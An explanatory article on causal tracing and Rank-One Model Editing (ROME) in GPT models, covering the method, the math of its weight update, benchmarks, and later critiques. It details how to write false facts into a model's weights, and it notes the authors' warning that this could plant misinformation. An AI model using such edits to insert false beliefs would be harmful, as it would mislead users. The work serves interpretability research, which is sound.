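# ROME and causal tracing: locating and editing factual associations in GPT

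## What did Meng and colleagues ask in 2022, and how was the paper received?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues, and it learns many facts in the process. For example, GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, continues "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Because the model learned this in training, the fact must be stored somewhere in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) set out to find where such facts are stored.

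Meng and colleagues concluded that GPT retrieves a fact in the feed-forward modules of its middle layers, while it processes the last token of the subject's name (the end of "Space Needle"). A small change to one weight matrix there can replace the fact with another. For example, the edited model gives Paris as the Space Needle's location across several wordings of the prompt, and its answers about other landmarks mostly stay the same.

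On their project page, Meng and colleagues give two reasons for trying to locate facts inside a model. The first is to understand large networks, whose internal computations are obscure. The second is to fix models, which are often wrong or biased, or hold private information. Someone who could find a single fact might correct it without retraining the whole model. They also warn that the same ability would let people plant misinformation.

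Earlier research on stored facts mostly studied masked models such as BERT, which fill in a blank using the text on both sides. Meng and colleagues studied GPT, which is autoregressive, meaning that it predicts each next word from the text before it.

### Facts, tokens and layers

Meng and colleagues write a fact as a knowledge tuple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle) or (Megan Rapinoe, plays sport professionally, soccer). To check whether a model has the fact, they prompt it with the subject and relation and see whether it continues with the object. This tests the fact only from subject to object, so it can't show whether a prompt about a famous tower in Seattle would lead the model to the Space Needle.

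GPT is a transformer, the standard architecture for large language models. It cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a list of 1,600 numbers in GPT-2 XL. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (48 in GPT-2 XL). After every layer the model holds one vector per token, the hidden state. Lay out the tokens along one side and the layers along the other, and the result is a grid with a hidden state in every cell. Each layer fills in its part of the grid by addition:

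```
h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)
```

Here h(i, l) is the hidden state of token i after layer l. The term a(i, l) comes from the layer's attention module, which copies information from token i and the tokens before it. The term m(i, l) comes from the layer's feed-forward module, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on token i alone. After the last layer, the model computes its prediction from the last token's hidden state.

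This layout limits where a fact could be. A token's hidden state depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the state at "Needle" is the same whether the sentence goes on to the tower's city, its height or its architect. An MLP processes each token separately, so its output at "Needle" can reach the end of the prompt only through attention.

Inside the MLP there are two weight matrices, W_fc and W_proj:

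```
m = W_proj · σ( W_fc · γ(a + h_previous) )
```

The function γ rescales the input to a standard range. W_fc widens it, from 1,600 numbers to 6,400 in GPT-2 XL, and σ pushes most of the negative ones towards zero. W_proj then brings the vector back to its original width. Meng and colleagues call the wide vector that enters W_proj the key, and the vector that comes out the value. (Attention modules have keys and values too, but those are something else.)

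### How a matrix can hold a memory

The terms "key" and "value" fit an idea from 1972, when Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson each described how a matrix can act as an associative memory. Multiplying the matrix by a key returns the value that goes with that key.

The smallest such memory holds one pair. Multiplying the value v, written as a column, by the key k, written as a row, gives a rank-one matrix, in which every row is a multiple of k. Multiplying this matrix by an input x gives v scaled by the dot product of k and x. The output is stronger the more x points in the direction of k, and it is zero when x is at right angles to k.

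Adding the rank-one matrices of several key-value pairs stores them all in one matrix. Kowshik and Feucht (2024) explain in *Factual Association*, course notes from Bau's lab, that recall is exact if the keys all have length one and are at right angles to each other, because every term except the matching one becomes zero. For example, the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) with the values (3, 5) and (2, −1) give a matrix with rows (3, 2) and (5, −1). Multiplying it by (1, 0) gives back (3, 5). An input between the two keys, such as (0.6, 0.8), gives (3.4, 2.2), a blend of both values.

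At most 6,400 keys with 6,400 entries each can be at right angles to one another, so a matrix that stores more pairs than that blends some of them and can only be approximately right. The usual choice is the matrix W that minimizes the squared differences between Wk and v, summed over all pairs. The best way to then add one more pair exactly, while disturbing the others as little as possible, is to add a single rank-one matrix to W. The paper's editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), is named after this correction.

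Meng and colleagues hypothesize that W_proj behaves like a memory of this sort, although nobody designed GPT's MLP modules to be memories. They present ROME primarily as a test of this hypothesis. If they can write a new key–value pair into the matrix and the model then handles the new fact much as it handles its other facts, the hypothesis is probably close to correct.

### The work the paper joined

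Mor Geva and colleagues had proposed a similar idea in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021). They treated each neuron, one entry in the wide vector, as a unit of memory. Meng and colleagues work with whole vectors, so a memory is a direction in the space of keys and may involve many neurons at once.

Causal tracing, the method for locating facts, builds on *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (2020) by Jesse Vig and colleagues, including Belinkov. Causal mediation analysis measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Vig and colleagues applied it to the parts of a language model and traced gender bias to a handful of attention heads, the units that make up an attention module. Causal tracing applies the same reasoning to facts and hidden states.

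Bau brought the editing technique from computer vision. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), he and his colleagues had treated a layer of an image generator as an associative memory and written new rules into it, so that it generated images of horses wearing hats and trees growing out of church towers. Inserting a rule into that network's convolutional layers required optimization, whereas a formula gives the update directly for the fully connected matrix in a transformer's MLP.

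Other groups already had ways to change a fact in a language model, and Meng and colleagues compared ROME with five of them:

- Fine-tuning (FT) continues ordinary training on the new statement, in one layer, and stops early.
- Constrained fine-tuning (FT+L), from Chen Zhu and colleagues (2020), does the same under a cap on how far any single weight may move.
- Knowledge Editor (KE), from Nicola De Cao and colleagues (2021), is a second network that predicts a weight change from the text of the new fact and the model's gradients.
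- MEND, from Eric Mitchell and colleagues (2021), is also a second network, which converts the gradient from one fine-tuning step into a small low-rank weight change.
- Knowledge Neurons (KN), from Damai Dai and colleagues (2021), picks out the neurons that seem to carry a fact and alters the matching parts of W_proj.

Unlike KE and MEND, ROME does not require training a second network on example edits before it can edit a model. Knowledge Neurons is most similar to ROME, since it also locates a fact before changing it, but it works on individual neurons.

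### From "factual knowledge" to "factual associations"

In February and March 2022, Meng and colleagues' paper was titled *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT* and differed somewhat from the version now cited. It was organized around a contrast between knowing and saying. In the abstract, they proposed two distinct sets of neurons, one for knowing an abstract fact and one for saying a concrete word. They placed knowing in the MLP modules at the subject's last token and saying in the attention modules at the end of the prompt.

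Meng and colleagues supported the contrast with an experiment on 350 counterfactuals, false statements that they taught to GPT-2 XL either by a ROME edit to an MLP or by fine-tuning attention weights. Both methods could get the model to recite the new statement, though the attention edits failed more often, and both left other subjects almost untouched. When the researchers reworded the prompt, ROME usually still made the new fact more likely, while the attention edits almost never carried over. They concluded that training the late attention modules teaches the model a sentence by rote.

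The version for NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference, has "Factual Associations" in its title, and neither "knowing" nor "saying" appears in the abstract. The new abstract replaces the first one's two sets of neurons with "a distinct set of steps" in the middle-layer feed-forward modules. Meng and colleagues also toned down their claims about editing. The early text ended with "state-of-the-art knowledge editing results". In the later abstract, they describe ROME as "comparable to existing methods" on zero-shot relation extraction, a standard question-answering test, and claim an advantage only on CounterFact, their own dataset of false facts. On that dataset, they report that ROME keeps both specificity (similar subjects stay as they were) and generalization (paraphrases follow the edit), while rival methods lose one or the other.

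"Association" is the better word for what the experiments measure, which is whether a subject and a relation bring up a particular object. A person who knows that the Eiffel Tower has moved to Rome also stops believing that it is in Paris, and no number of paraphrases can show that a model has made that adjustment. Meng and colleagues kept specificity and generalization as their tests, though, and still describe them on the project page as hallmarks of knowledge, under the motto that knowing differs from saying, so their view may have changed less than their wording.

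### Reception, and the step to MEMIT

Meng and colleagues presented the work as a poster at NeurIPS. By then it had an audience outside the conference. Yannic Kilcher, who explains machine-learning papers on YouTube, interviewed the authors, and the Lifeboat Foundation (2022) reposted his video on 6 November. Two days later He (2022), writing for the trade outlet Synced, credited the paper with pinpointing the "crucial role" of these modules in storing facts, a stronger claim than the "important role" in the paper's abstract. The attention has lasted. Paper Digest's *Most Influential NEURIPS 2022 Paper* (2026) ranks it tenth among the papers from that year's conference, though a tracking site's ranking may not be a reliable measure of influence.

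The paper also found readers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend. Although the paper is not about alignment, its final version acknowledges an AI alignment grant from Open Philanthropy. The early version lists funding from DARPA (the US defence research agency), the Israel Science Foundation and two fellowships, but no alignment funder.

In a December 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, *But is it really in Rome*, Jacques Thibodeau called the paper "one of the most influential papers in the prosaic alignment community", meaning people who work on aligning systems built with current methods. Thibodeau, like some others in that community, hoped that precise editing of facts might eventually help researchers find the process by which a model searches for plans and change what it searches for. After some months with ROME, he was sceptical. The edits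 depended heavily on the exact name of the subject, which surprised many people in the community. Thibodeau did not hold this against Meng and colleagues, who had never set out to change a model's whole picture of the world and who discussed these limits near the end of the Kilcher interview.

In October 2022, Meng and colleagues released MEMIT (*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*), which extends ROME to thousands of facts. ROME changes one layer, and by Thibodeau's account it could make only about ten edits before the model's performance degraded. MEMIT spreads the changes over several neighbouring layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, an open model with about six billion parameters).

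Thibodeau took the success of the multi-layer edits as a sign that factual knowledge is less local than people had hoped. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues went further and disputed that causal tracing shows which layer to edit. MEMIT by itself, though, is fairly consistent with what Meng and colleagues had proposed. They hypothesized that the outputs of many middle-layer MLP modules add up, and that any one of those modules could store a given fact equally well. This would tie a fact to a token and a range of layers, rather than to a single layer.

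## How does causal tracing find where a model recalls a fact, and what did it find?

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to link factual recall to the last subject token and the middle layers. They damage the input so that the model no longer predicts the right answer, then restore one hidden state at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. Earlier researchers had often trained a separate classifier to read information out of hidden states, but a classifier can pick up information that the model never uses. Causal tracing gives better evidence that a state matters because it tests whether restoring that state changes the model's own prediction.

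### Three runs of one prompt

For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the procedure goes as follows:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the subject's embeddings, the vectors that represent "Space Needle" before the first layer. The rest of the prompt stays intact. The model has now lost much of what identifies the tower, and its answer is probably wrong.
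3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but overwrite the hidden state at one token and one layer with the saved clean version. The later layers then compute as usual, from one clean state and many damaged ones.

The noise is Gaussian, with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings. Since a single draw could be unusually harmful or harmless, Meng and colleagues repeat the procedure with ten draws. Each cell in the grid of tokens and layers needs its own restored run, which comes to 288 runs for a six-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

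Two differences summarize the results. P stands for the probability that the model gives to the correct answer:

```
total effect:     TE = P(clean run) − P(corrupted run)
indirect effect:  IE = P(restored run) − P(corrupted run)
```

Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 60% in the clean run, 10% in the corrupted run, and 40% in the corrupted run with one state restored to its clean value. The total effect is 50 percentage points, and the indirect effect of that state is 30. The indirect effects of different states don't necessarily add up to the total effect, because neighbouring states often carry the same information.

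### An early site and a late site

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL gets right. To collect them, they had the model continue prompts built from CounterFact's templates, kept the texts in which it named the correct object before any other capitalized word, and cut each text off just before the object. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.47% in the corrupted runs. They report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

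Strong indirect effects appeared in two places. One was the late site, in the last layers at the prompt's last token. This was expected, because the model computes its prediction from that token's final state, so restoring the state's clean value fully restores the clean answer.

The early site, in the middle layers at the last subject token, was the new finding. Restoring that token's state after layer 15 (counting from 0) raised the correct answer's probability by 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of the total effect. In the Space Needle prompt, this token comes just before the words "is in downtown".

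A hidden state is a running sum of attention and MLP outputs, so Meng and colleagues also restored the two kinds of output separately. Restoring a single module had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time, from four below the chosen layer to five above it. At the last subject token, the average effect peaked at 6.6 percentage points for MLP modules, with the window centred on layer 17, and at only 1.6 points for attention modules. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, where restoring a window centred on layer 32 raised the probability of the correct answer to 16.5%, about 8 points above the corrupted runs.

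### Cutting off the MLP modules

Those figures don't show whether a clean state in a low layer already holds the fact or only identifies the subject, so that later MLP modules can look the fact up. To find out, Meng and colleagues severed the MLP modules. They recorded each module's output at the subject token in the corrupted run. Then they restored a clean hidden state as before, but held the MLP outputs at that token to the recorded values. The clean state could still influence the answer through attention, but no longer through the MLP modules above it.

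With the MLP modules frozen, states in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention modules instead produced no such transition. The likely explanation is that a low-layer state identifies the Space Needle, and the middle MLP modules then add stored information about it. By the higher layers, the hidden state already contains that information, so the prediction no longer depends on the MLP modules at that token. This is better evidence for a lookup than the 6.6-point peak, because it shows that a low-layer state's effect depends on the MLP modules.

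Meng and colleagues proposed the localized factual association hypothesis based on these results. Under this hypothesis, each middle-layer MLP module receives a vector that encodes the subject and outputs properties of that subject. These outputs add up at the last subject token, and attention in the higher layers copies the sum to the end of the prompt.

The hypothesis also includes the conjecture that any one of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. Meng and colleagues based this partly on a 2021 finding by Sumu Zhao and colleagues that a transformer's layers can be swapped with little change in behaviour. If they are right, a peak at layer 15 or 17 marks only the centre of a region. Tracing can't test this conjecture because it follows the recall of facts already in the model and can't show where else they could have been stored.

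### How local is the effect?

The effect is fairly spread out across layers. Restoring a single MLP output did almost nothing, and Meng and colleagues instead restored windows of ten layers, each about a fifth of GPT-2 XL. For most prompts, some window restored most of the answer's probability. The best window for each prompt raised it to 23.6% on average, close to the 27.0% in the clean run. Meng and colleagues took this to mean that the decisive information accumulates over several layers.

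Some prompts don't follow the average pattern across tokens. In a prompt about the file system NTFS, the decisive MLP outputs are at the last letter of the name, as the hypothesis predicts. In a very similar prompt about Windows Media Player, they are at "Windows", and the last words of the name matter little. In a prompt about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive word is "Mitsubishi", and in one about where Madame de Montesson died, it is "Madame". Perhaps the model recalls a fact as soon as it has processed enough of the name to suggest the answer. "Windows" suggests Microsoft, for example, while "Space" alone doesn't suggest Seattle, where the Space Needle is. With "Madame", the model seems more likely to be guessing from a French title than recalling a fact about one person. In other prompts, no part of the subject had a strong effect. One trace suggested that the model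 had guessed "piano" mainly from the word "performing".

The last subject token might appear important because it is the last token that receives noise. To check this, Meng and colleagues also added noise to the token after the subject. The effects became somewhat smaller but stayed concentrated at the last subject token, which suggests that its importance doesn't come mainly from where the noise ends.

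Meng and colleagues also found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large, GPT-J and the open 20-billion-parameter model GPT-NeoX, though the layers with the strongest effects differed between models. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first few layers at the last subject token had a more visible effect than in GPT-2 XL. They said attention weights may play a larger part in storing facts in those two models.

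### Random noise or another subject

The corrupted run depends on how the subject is damaged, and Meng and colleagues tried several methods. Noise with the same mean and covariance as real token embeddings gave usable traces, as did noise from a uniform distribution, though the effects were smaller. Noise of one standard deviation did so little damage that restoring a state had almost nothing to recover. All of these variants replace ordinary input with a noisy subject unlike any the model encounters during training, so its internal states may behave differently than they would on ordinary text.

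Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared corrupting a prompt with noise to a more natural method, replacing its subject with another. They assembled 145 pairs of factual prompts, matched in token count but with different answers. One pair asks which cities the Eiffel Tower and Kinkakuji Temple are in. They replaced the first prompt's subject with the second's, then restored MLP outputs from the original run, five layers at a time. Copying internal states from one run of a model into another in this way is called activation patching.

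With noise, Zhang and Nanda found a clear peak near layer 16 of GPT-2 XL, much as Meng and colleagues had. When they swapped subjects instead, the peak barely stood out. Across several window sizes, the peaks were two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects. Zhang and Nanda do not call the noise results illusory. But in GPT-J, swapping the numbers in addition and subtraction problems gave sharper peaks than noise did.

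Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms as well as removing information. Their evidence comes from a task that doesn't involve factual recall, in which the smallest GPT-2 has to finish a sentence like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". In clean prompts, a group of attention heads gives 58% of its attention to the correct name. Swapping the names preserves this pattern with the roles reversed, but noise splits the attention, with 26% on one name and 21% on the other. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative.

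Another possible reason for the gap is that swapping the subject removes less information than adding noise. The Eiffel Tower and Kinkakuji Temple are both famous landmarks in cities, so that information survives the swap, and restoring a state has no effect by supplying it. Under noise, restoring the same information does add to the measured effect. The swap is therefore probably the better test of where the model recalls Paris in particular, and it shows an early peak in the MLP modules that is real but much weaker than the original maps suggest. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods only on MLP outputs, so their results don't show how much the 8.7-point effect of the whole hidden state would shrink under a swap.

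The choice of measure matters too. A model gives each possible next token a score, the logit, before it converts the scores into probabilities. Zhang and Nanda measured the gap between the logits of the two answers (Paris and Kyoto, say) and compared the result with ordinary probability. For each, they divided the summed effects at the last subject token by those at the subject's middle tokens:

| Kind of damage | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
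|---|---|---|
| Another subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When effects are measured by logit difference, the last subject token hardly stands out, and with noise corruption the middle tokens have a larger effect. Probability can exaggerate such contrasts, because raising an unlikely answer's logit barely changes its probability until the answer is close to being the model's top prediction. Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference, partly because probability can miss components that work against the right answer.

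Zhang and Nanda also compared restoring a window of MLP layers at once with restoring each layer alone and summing the effects. If the layers contributed separately, the two should be about equal. With the original settings of noise and probability, windows of three, five and ten layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sums. The layers may produce something together that none produces alone, which would fit the idea that facts accumulate over several MLP modules. But restoring a window also keeps damaged information from passing through those layers, which could raise the peak even if the layers store nothing. Zhang and Nanda advise trying single layers first and treating a window's result as a joint effect.

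### Enough to restore the answer, or needed for it?

Causal tracing puts clean states into a damaged run. The reverse experiment puts damaged states into a clean run and looks for the ones that break the answer. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), restoring clean states shows which ones are sufficient to bring the answer back, while inserting damaged states shows which ones are necessary to keep it.

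They illustrate the difference with a component C that depends on two others, A and B. If C needs both, restoring A alone has no effect because B is still damaged, so an experiment that restores one component at a time misses both. If C needs only one, restoring A brings the answer back, but damaging A in a clean run changes nothing because B still works. Causal tracing can therefore miss modules that work only in combination, and it can pick out a state that the model doesn't need.

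A clean state or MLP output also reflects the work of all the earlier layers, which received clean input too. If restoring the state after layer 15 brings back "Seattle", the information had reached that point by layer 15, but a lower layer may have supplied it. The severed-MLP experiment shows that low-layer states can't bring the answer back unless the MLP modules respond to them, which comes close to a test of necessity. But the test takes place in a damaged run, so it doesn't show that a normal prompt would fail without those modules.

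Heimersheim and Nanda also report that researchers have largely stopped using Gaussian noise, since the model can still find the answer when the noise is slightly weaker than what Meng and colleagues used. They advise against the name "causal tracing", which some people use for the noise method and others for any experiment that restores clean states.

### Traces of newer models

Two papers from 2026 apply the original method to newer open models to choose which layers to edit. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) reproduced the averaged maps and the severed-module experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model from Google. At the last subject token, the gap between the results of severing the MLP modules and severing the attention modules was largest in layers 3 to 10. They kept the ten-layer windows for their module maps, so each window covers 38% of the model's layers.

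Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, traced three other models, each before and after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They restored single hidden states and divided each indirect effect by the total effect, so that 1 means full recovery of the clean probability. These are the strongest layers at the last subject token:

| Model | Layers | Peak before tuning | Peak after tuning |
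|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 32 | layer 11 (0.34) | layer 12 (0.31) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | layer 4 (0.28) | layer 4 (0.34) |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | layer 8 (0.83) | layer 14 (1.11) |

In OLMo 2, the effect peaks about a third of the way up the layers, as it does in GPT-2 XL. In Llama 3.1, it peaks below the middle layers. Kwon and colleagues report effects only for whole hidden states at the last subject token, so the table can't show whether another token would matter more or how MLP and attention modules compare.

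The shift in Qwen3 is smaller than the peak layers suggest. Layer 14 was already the third strongest before tuning, and layer 8 still scored about 0.81 afterwards. In the tuned model, every layer from 8 to 17 scored about 0.7 or more, a wide range that fits poorly with Kwon and colleagues' reading of the high values as a sign of highly localized storage. The samples are also small, at 41 to 62 prompts per model, because Kwon and colleagues started with 100 and kept only those in which noise lowered the correct answer's probability by more than one percentage point. Dividing by a total effect of only a percentage point or two can produce very large ratios, and a few such prompts might account for part of Qwen3's lead.

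## How does ROME rewrite a fact, and how much does the edit change?

Causal tracing shows where GPT retrieves facts it already has. ROME tests the same theory by writing a new fact into the weights. The sample request in Meng and colleagues' code repository, *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)*, has three parts: a prompt ("{} plays the sport of"), a subject (LeBron James) and a new object (football). The request doesn't include the old answer, basketball. ROME makes the new answer more likely but does not specifically target the old one.

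### From a sentence to a weight change

ROME turns the requested edit into a key k* and a value v*, then changes W_proj in one layer so that the matrix maps k* to v*. In GPT-2 XL this is layer 18, near the centre of the region that causal tracing identified.

1. To find the key, ROME runs the subject's name through the model and records the vector that enters W_proj at the last subject token. This vector varies with the text before the name, so ROME averages it over about 20 short random prefixes. Without prefixes, the overall score on CounterFact drops from 89.2 to 86.1.
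2. To find the value, ROME looks for a vector z that makes the model predict the new object when z replaces the MLP module's output at the last subject token. It adjusts z by gradient descent for at most 20 steps and leaves the model's weights alone. The quantity to minimize has two parts:

```
average of −log P(new object | prefix + prompt)
  + KL divergence from the original predictions for "{subject} is a"
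```

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The second part penalizes any z that makes the model describe the subject as a different kind of thing, for example by describing LeBron James as a place.

3. To insert the pair, ROME adds a rank-one matrix to W_proj, written W here:

```
Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ
Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀ k*)
```

The term v* − Wk* is the desired output minus the current one, and C describes which keys are common. An edit takes about two seconds on one GPU.

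The state at "James" can't depend on later words, so the edited module gives much the same new output there whether the rest of the prompt is about his sport or his birthplace.

### Why the formula has this form

Let the columns of K be the keys already in the memory, and the columns of V their values. Meng and colleagues assume that W is the least-squares fit, which minimizes ‖WK − V‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives WKKᵀ = VKᵀ.

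The new matrix Ŵ should minimize the same error, but it must also satisfy Ŵk* = v* exactly. The standard way to impose such a constraint is with Lagrange multipliers, here the vector Λ:

```
ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ        (derivative set to zero, with the constraint)
(Ŵ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ          (after subtracting WKKᵀ = VKᵀ, with C = KKᵀ)
Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ        (because C is symmetric)
```

Putting the last line into Ŵk* = v* gives the formula for Λ. The stored values V do not appear in it, so ROME needs only the distribution of the keys. Meng and colleagues estimated this from 100,000 keys recorded at every token of randomly chosen Wikipedia articles. They could use an average instead of the full sum KKᵀ because multiplying C by a constant leaves the update unchanged.

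A two-dimensional example shows what C does. Suppose W is the identity matrix, so every key returns itself, and the memory holds the key (1, 0) four times and the key (0, 1) once. Then C is diagonal, with entries 4 and 1. The edit should make k* = (1, 1) return v* = (1, 3):

```
C⁻¹k* = (0.25, 1)
(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* = 1.25
Λ = (0, 2) / 1.25 = (0, 1.6)
Ŵ = [[1, 0], [0.4, 2.6]]
```

The new matrix returns (1, 3) for (1, 1), as required. For the common key (1, 0), it now returns (1, 0.4), an error of 0.4. Ignoring C would give [[1, 0], [1, 2]], which also returns (1, 3) for (1, 1) but has an error of 1 on the common key. The error on the rare key (0, 1) is larger with C, at 1.6 instead of 1. With the common key counted four times, the total squared error is 3.2 with C and 5 without it.

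So an edit also changes the output for other keys. The size of the change depends on the other key's dot product with C⁻¹k*, and subjects with similar keys are likely to receive part of the edit.

### What a CounterFact record tests

CounterFact contains 21,919 records, each of which replaces a true fact with a false one. In one record, the headquarters of Gazi University move from Ankara to Glasgow. The edit uses the prompt "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", and the record supplies several kinds of test:

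- Two paraphrases, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in", test generalization.
- Ten neighbourhood prompts test specificity. They ask about other organizations based in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent and the airline AnadoluJet.
- Openings such as "One can get to Gazi University's headquarters by navigating" prompt the model to write longer text, which may reveal where it places the university.

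Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives Glasgow a higher probability than Ankara on the original prompt. The paraphrase score is the same measure for reworded prompts. The neighbourhood score is the share of neighbourhood prompts for which Ankara is still more probable than Glasgow. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three scores, so one low score lowers it sharply. The three scores compare only two answers, and Glasgow can be more probable than Ankara even if the model's top prediction is a third city.

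The older benchmark, zero-shot relation extraction (zsRE), uses true facts in question form and checks specificity with a random unrelated question. For example, one record pairs a question about when the Panzer 58 tank entered service with one about when the Wave Hill walk-off, an Australian strike, ended. Editing the fact about the tank is unlikely to affect the answer about the strike. On zsRE, every editor's specificity was between 23.2% and 24.9%, compared with 24.2% for unedited GPT-2 XL. CounterFact's neighbours share the relation and original object with the edited fact, so their keys are probably closer to the edited fact's key, and damage is more likely to show.

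### Results on single edits

Meng and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL on 7,500 CounterFact records, one edit at a time. The table gives percentages, except for the overall score:

| Editor | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| Knowledge Neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 |
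| Knowledge Editor | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 | 52.2 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

The paper bases its claim that ROME alone keeps both generalization and specificity on these scores. Fine-tuning changed the answers about many neighbouring subjects, while constrained fine-tuning often failed on paraphrases. ROME's neighbourhood score is less than three points below the unedited model's, so it did little damage on this test. Training MEND on CounterFact itself raised its paraphrase score to 97.0 but lowered its neighbourhood score to 5.5.

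ROME's edits also affected longer generated text. After an edit that made medicine Pierre Curie's field, GPT-2 XL described him working with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister. After another edit moved Liberty Island to Scotland, the model put Loch Lomond nearby, although the edit hadn't mentioned the lake. Some edits changed too much. When an edit made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, one generated text described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. Meng and colleagues call this "essence drift", and the KL term reduces it but doesn't always prevent it.

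Fifteen volunteers also compared texts about 50 inserted facts. When judging which text was more consistent with the new fact, they were 1.8 times as likely to choose ROME's as the one from constrained fine-tuning. They found ROME's text somewhat less fluent, although the two methods scored almost the same on the automatic fluency measure (621.9 for ROME and 621.4 for constrained fine-tuning). That measure mainly detects repetition, so it can miss other kinds of awkward writing.

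### Side effects when the prompt names the subject

CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts don't mention the edited subject. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) added the edited statement before each prompt. For example, after editing the model to give English as the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, they put that statement before a prompt asking for Montesquieu's native language. With this addition, ROME's neighbourhood score on GPT-2 XL fell from 76% to 14%.

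The added sentence also distracts the unedited model, whose score fell from 78% to 52%. But the ROME-edited model's score fell by more than twice as much, while the model edited with constrained fine-tuning still scored 38%. This weakens the claim that ROME doesn't affect other subjects. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also edited a smaller GPT-2 to place the Louvre in Rome. When the prompt mentioned the Louvre, the edited model gave Rome as Barack Obama's birthplace, probably because attention can still copy the altered vector at "Louvre" into predictions about anything that follows.

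### One direction and one name

Meng and colleagues say that an edit works in only one direction, so changing both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" takes two edits. In Thibodeau's LessWrong tests, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome still talked about the Colosseum when the prompt described a Roman landmark without naming the tower. In response to other prompts, it still mentioned the Eiffel Tower in Paris.

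*Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edited models can recall a new fact in reverse. For example, after an edit that makes Paris the capital of England, the reverse question asks for England's capital. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer to 98.0% of forward prompts but only 3.6% of reverse questions. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 98.7% and 0.2%. Every method tested that changes a model's weights did about as badly in reverse. Ordinary fine-tuning has the same weakness, so the result is as much evidence about how GPT-style models learn as it is about ROME. Supplying the new fact and worked examples in the prompt raised Llama 3's reverse score to 51.8%.

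Edits also depend on the subject's name. Thibodeau used an edit to change Jeff Bezos's language to French. Prompts with his name then produced French, but a prompt about the "founder of Amazon" did not. CounterFact can't detect this failure, because its paraphrases reword the relation and keep the name.

In another of Thibodeau's tests, an edit replaced milk with cow's poop as the source of cheese. It had no effect on "fromage", the French word for cheese, but it sometimes changed the answers for cheddar, feta and gouda. The formula could explain this, since an edit spreads to subjects with similar keys, and two words for the same thing need not have similar keys. But Thibodeau found the results sensitive to the prompt and did not measure the keys.

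### Questions that depend on the new fact

If the British prime minister changes, so does the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested edits with questions like this, which require a chain of two to four facts. GPT-J answered 40.5% of them correctly before editing. After ROME edits, it recalled 88.3% of the new facts but correctly answered only 7.4% of the questions that depended on them. Prompting the model to reason step by step raised this to 19.9%, above the roughly 12% for MEND and MEMIT. Some questions required up to four edits, which is a hard test for a method designed to change one fact.

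Part of the difficulty is that the model needs the facts in order. To name the country of the world's tallest building, GPT-J has to recall the Burj Khalifa and then look up where it is. If it identifies the building only after layer 5, a new location stored in layer 5 comes too early to help. In January 2026, He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, tested this with single edits to GPT-J and prompts that encouraged an immediate answer:

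| Edited layer | Correct when the edit changes the first fact | Correct when it changes the second fact | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 16.1% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 6.7% |

Writing the same fact into six layers raised the average to 31.6%, but it cut the neighbourhood score on CounterFact from 76.3 to 17.0.

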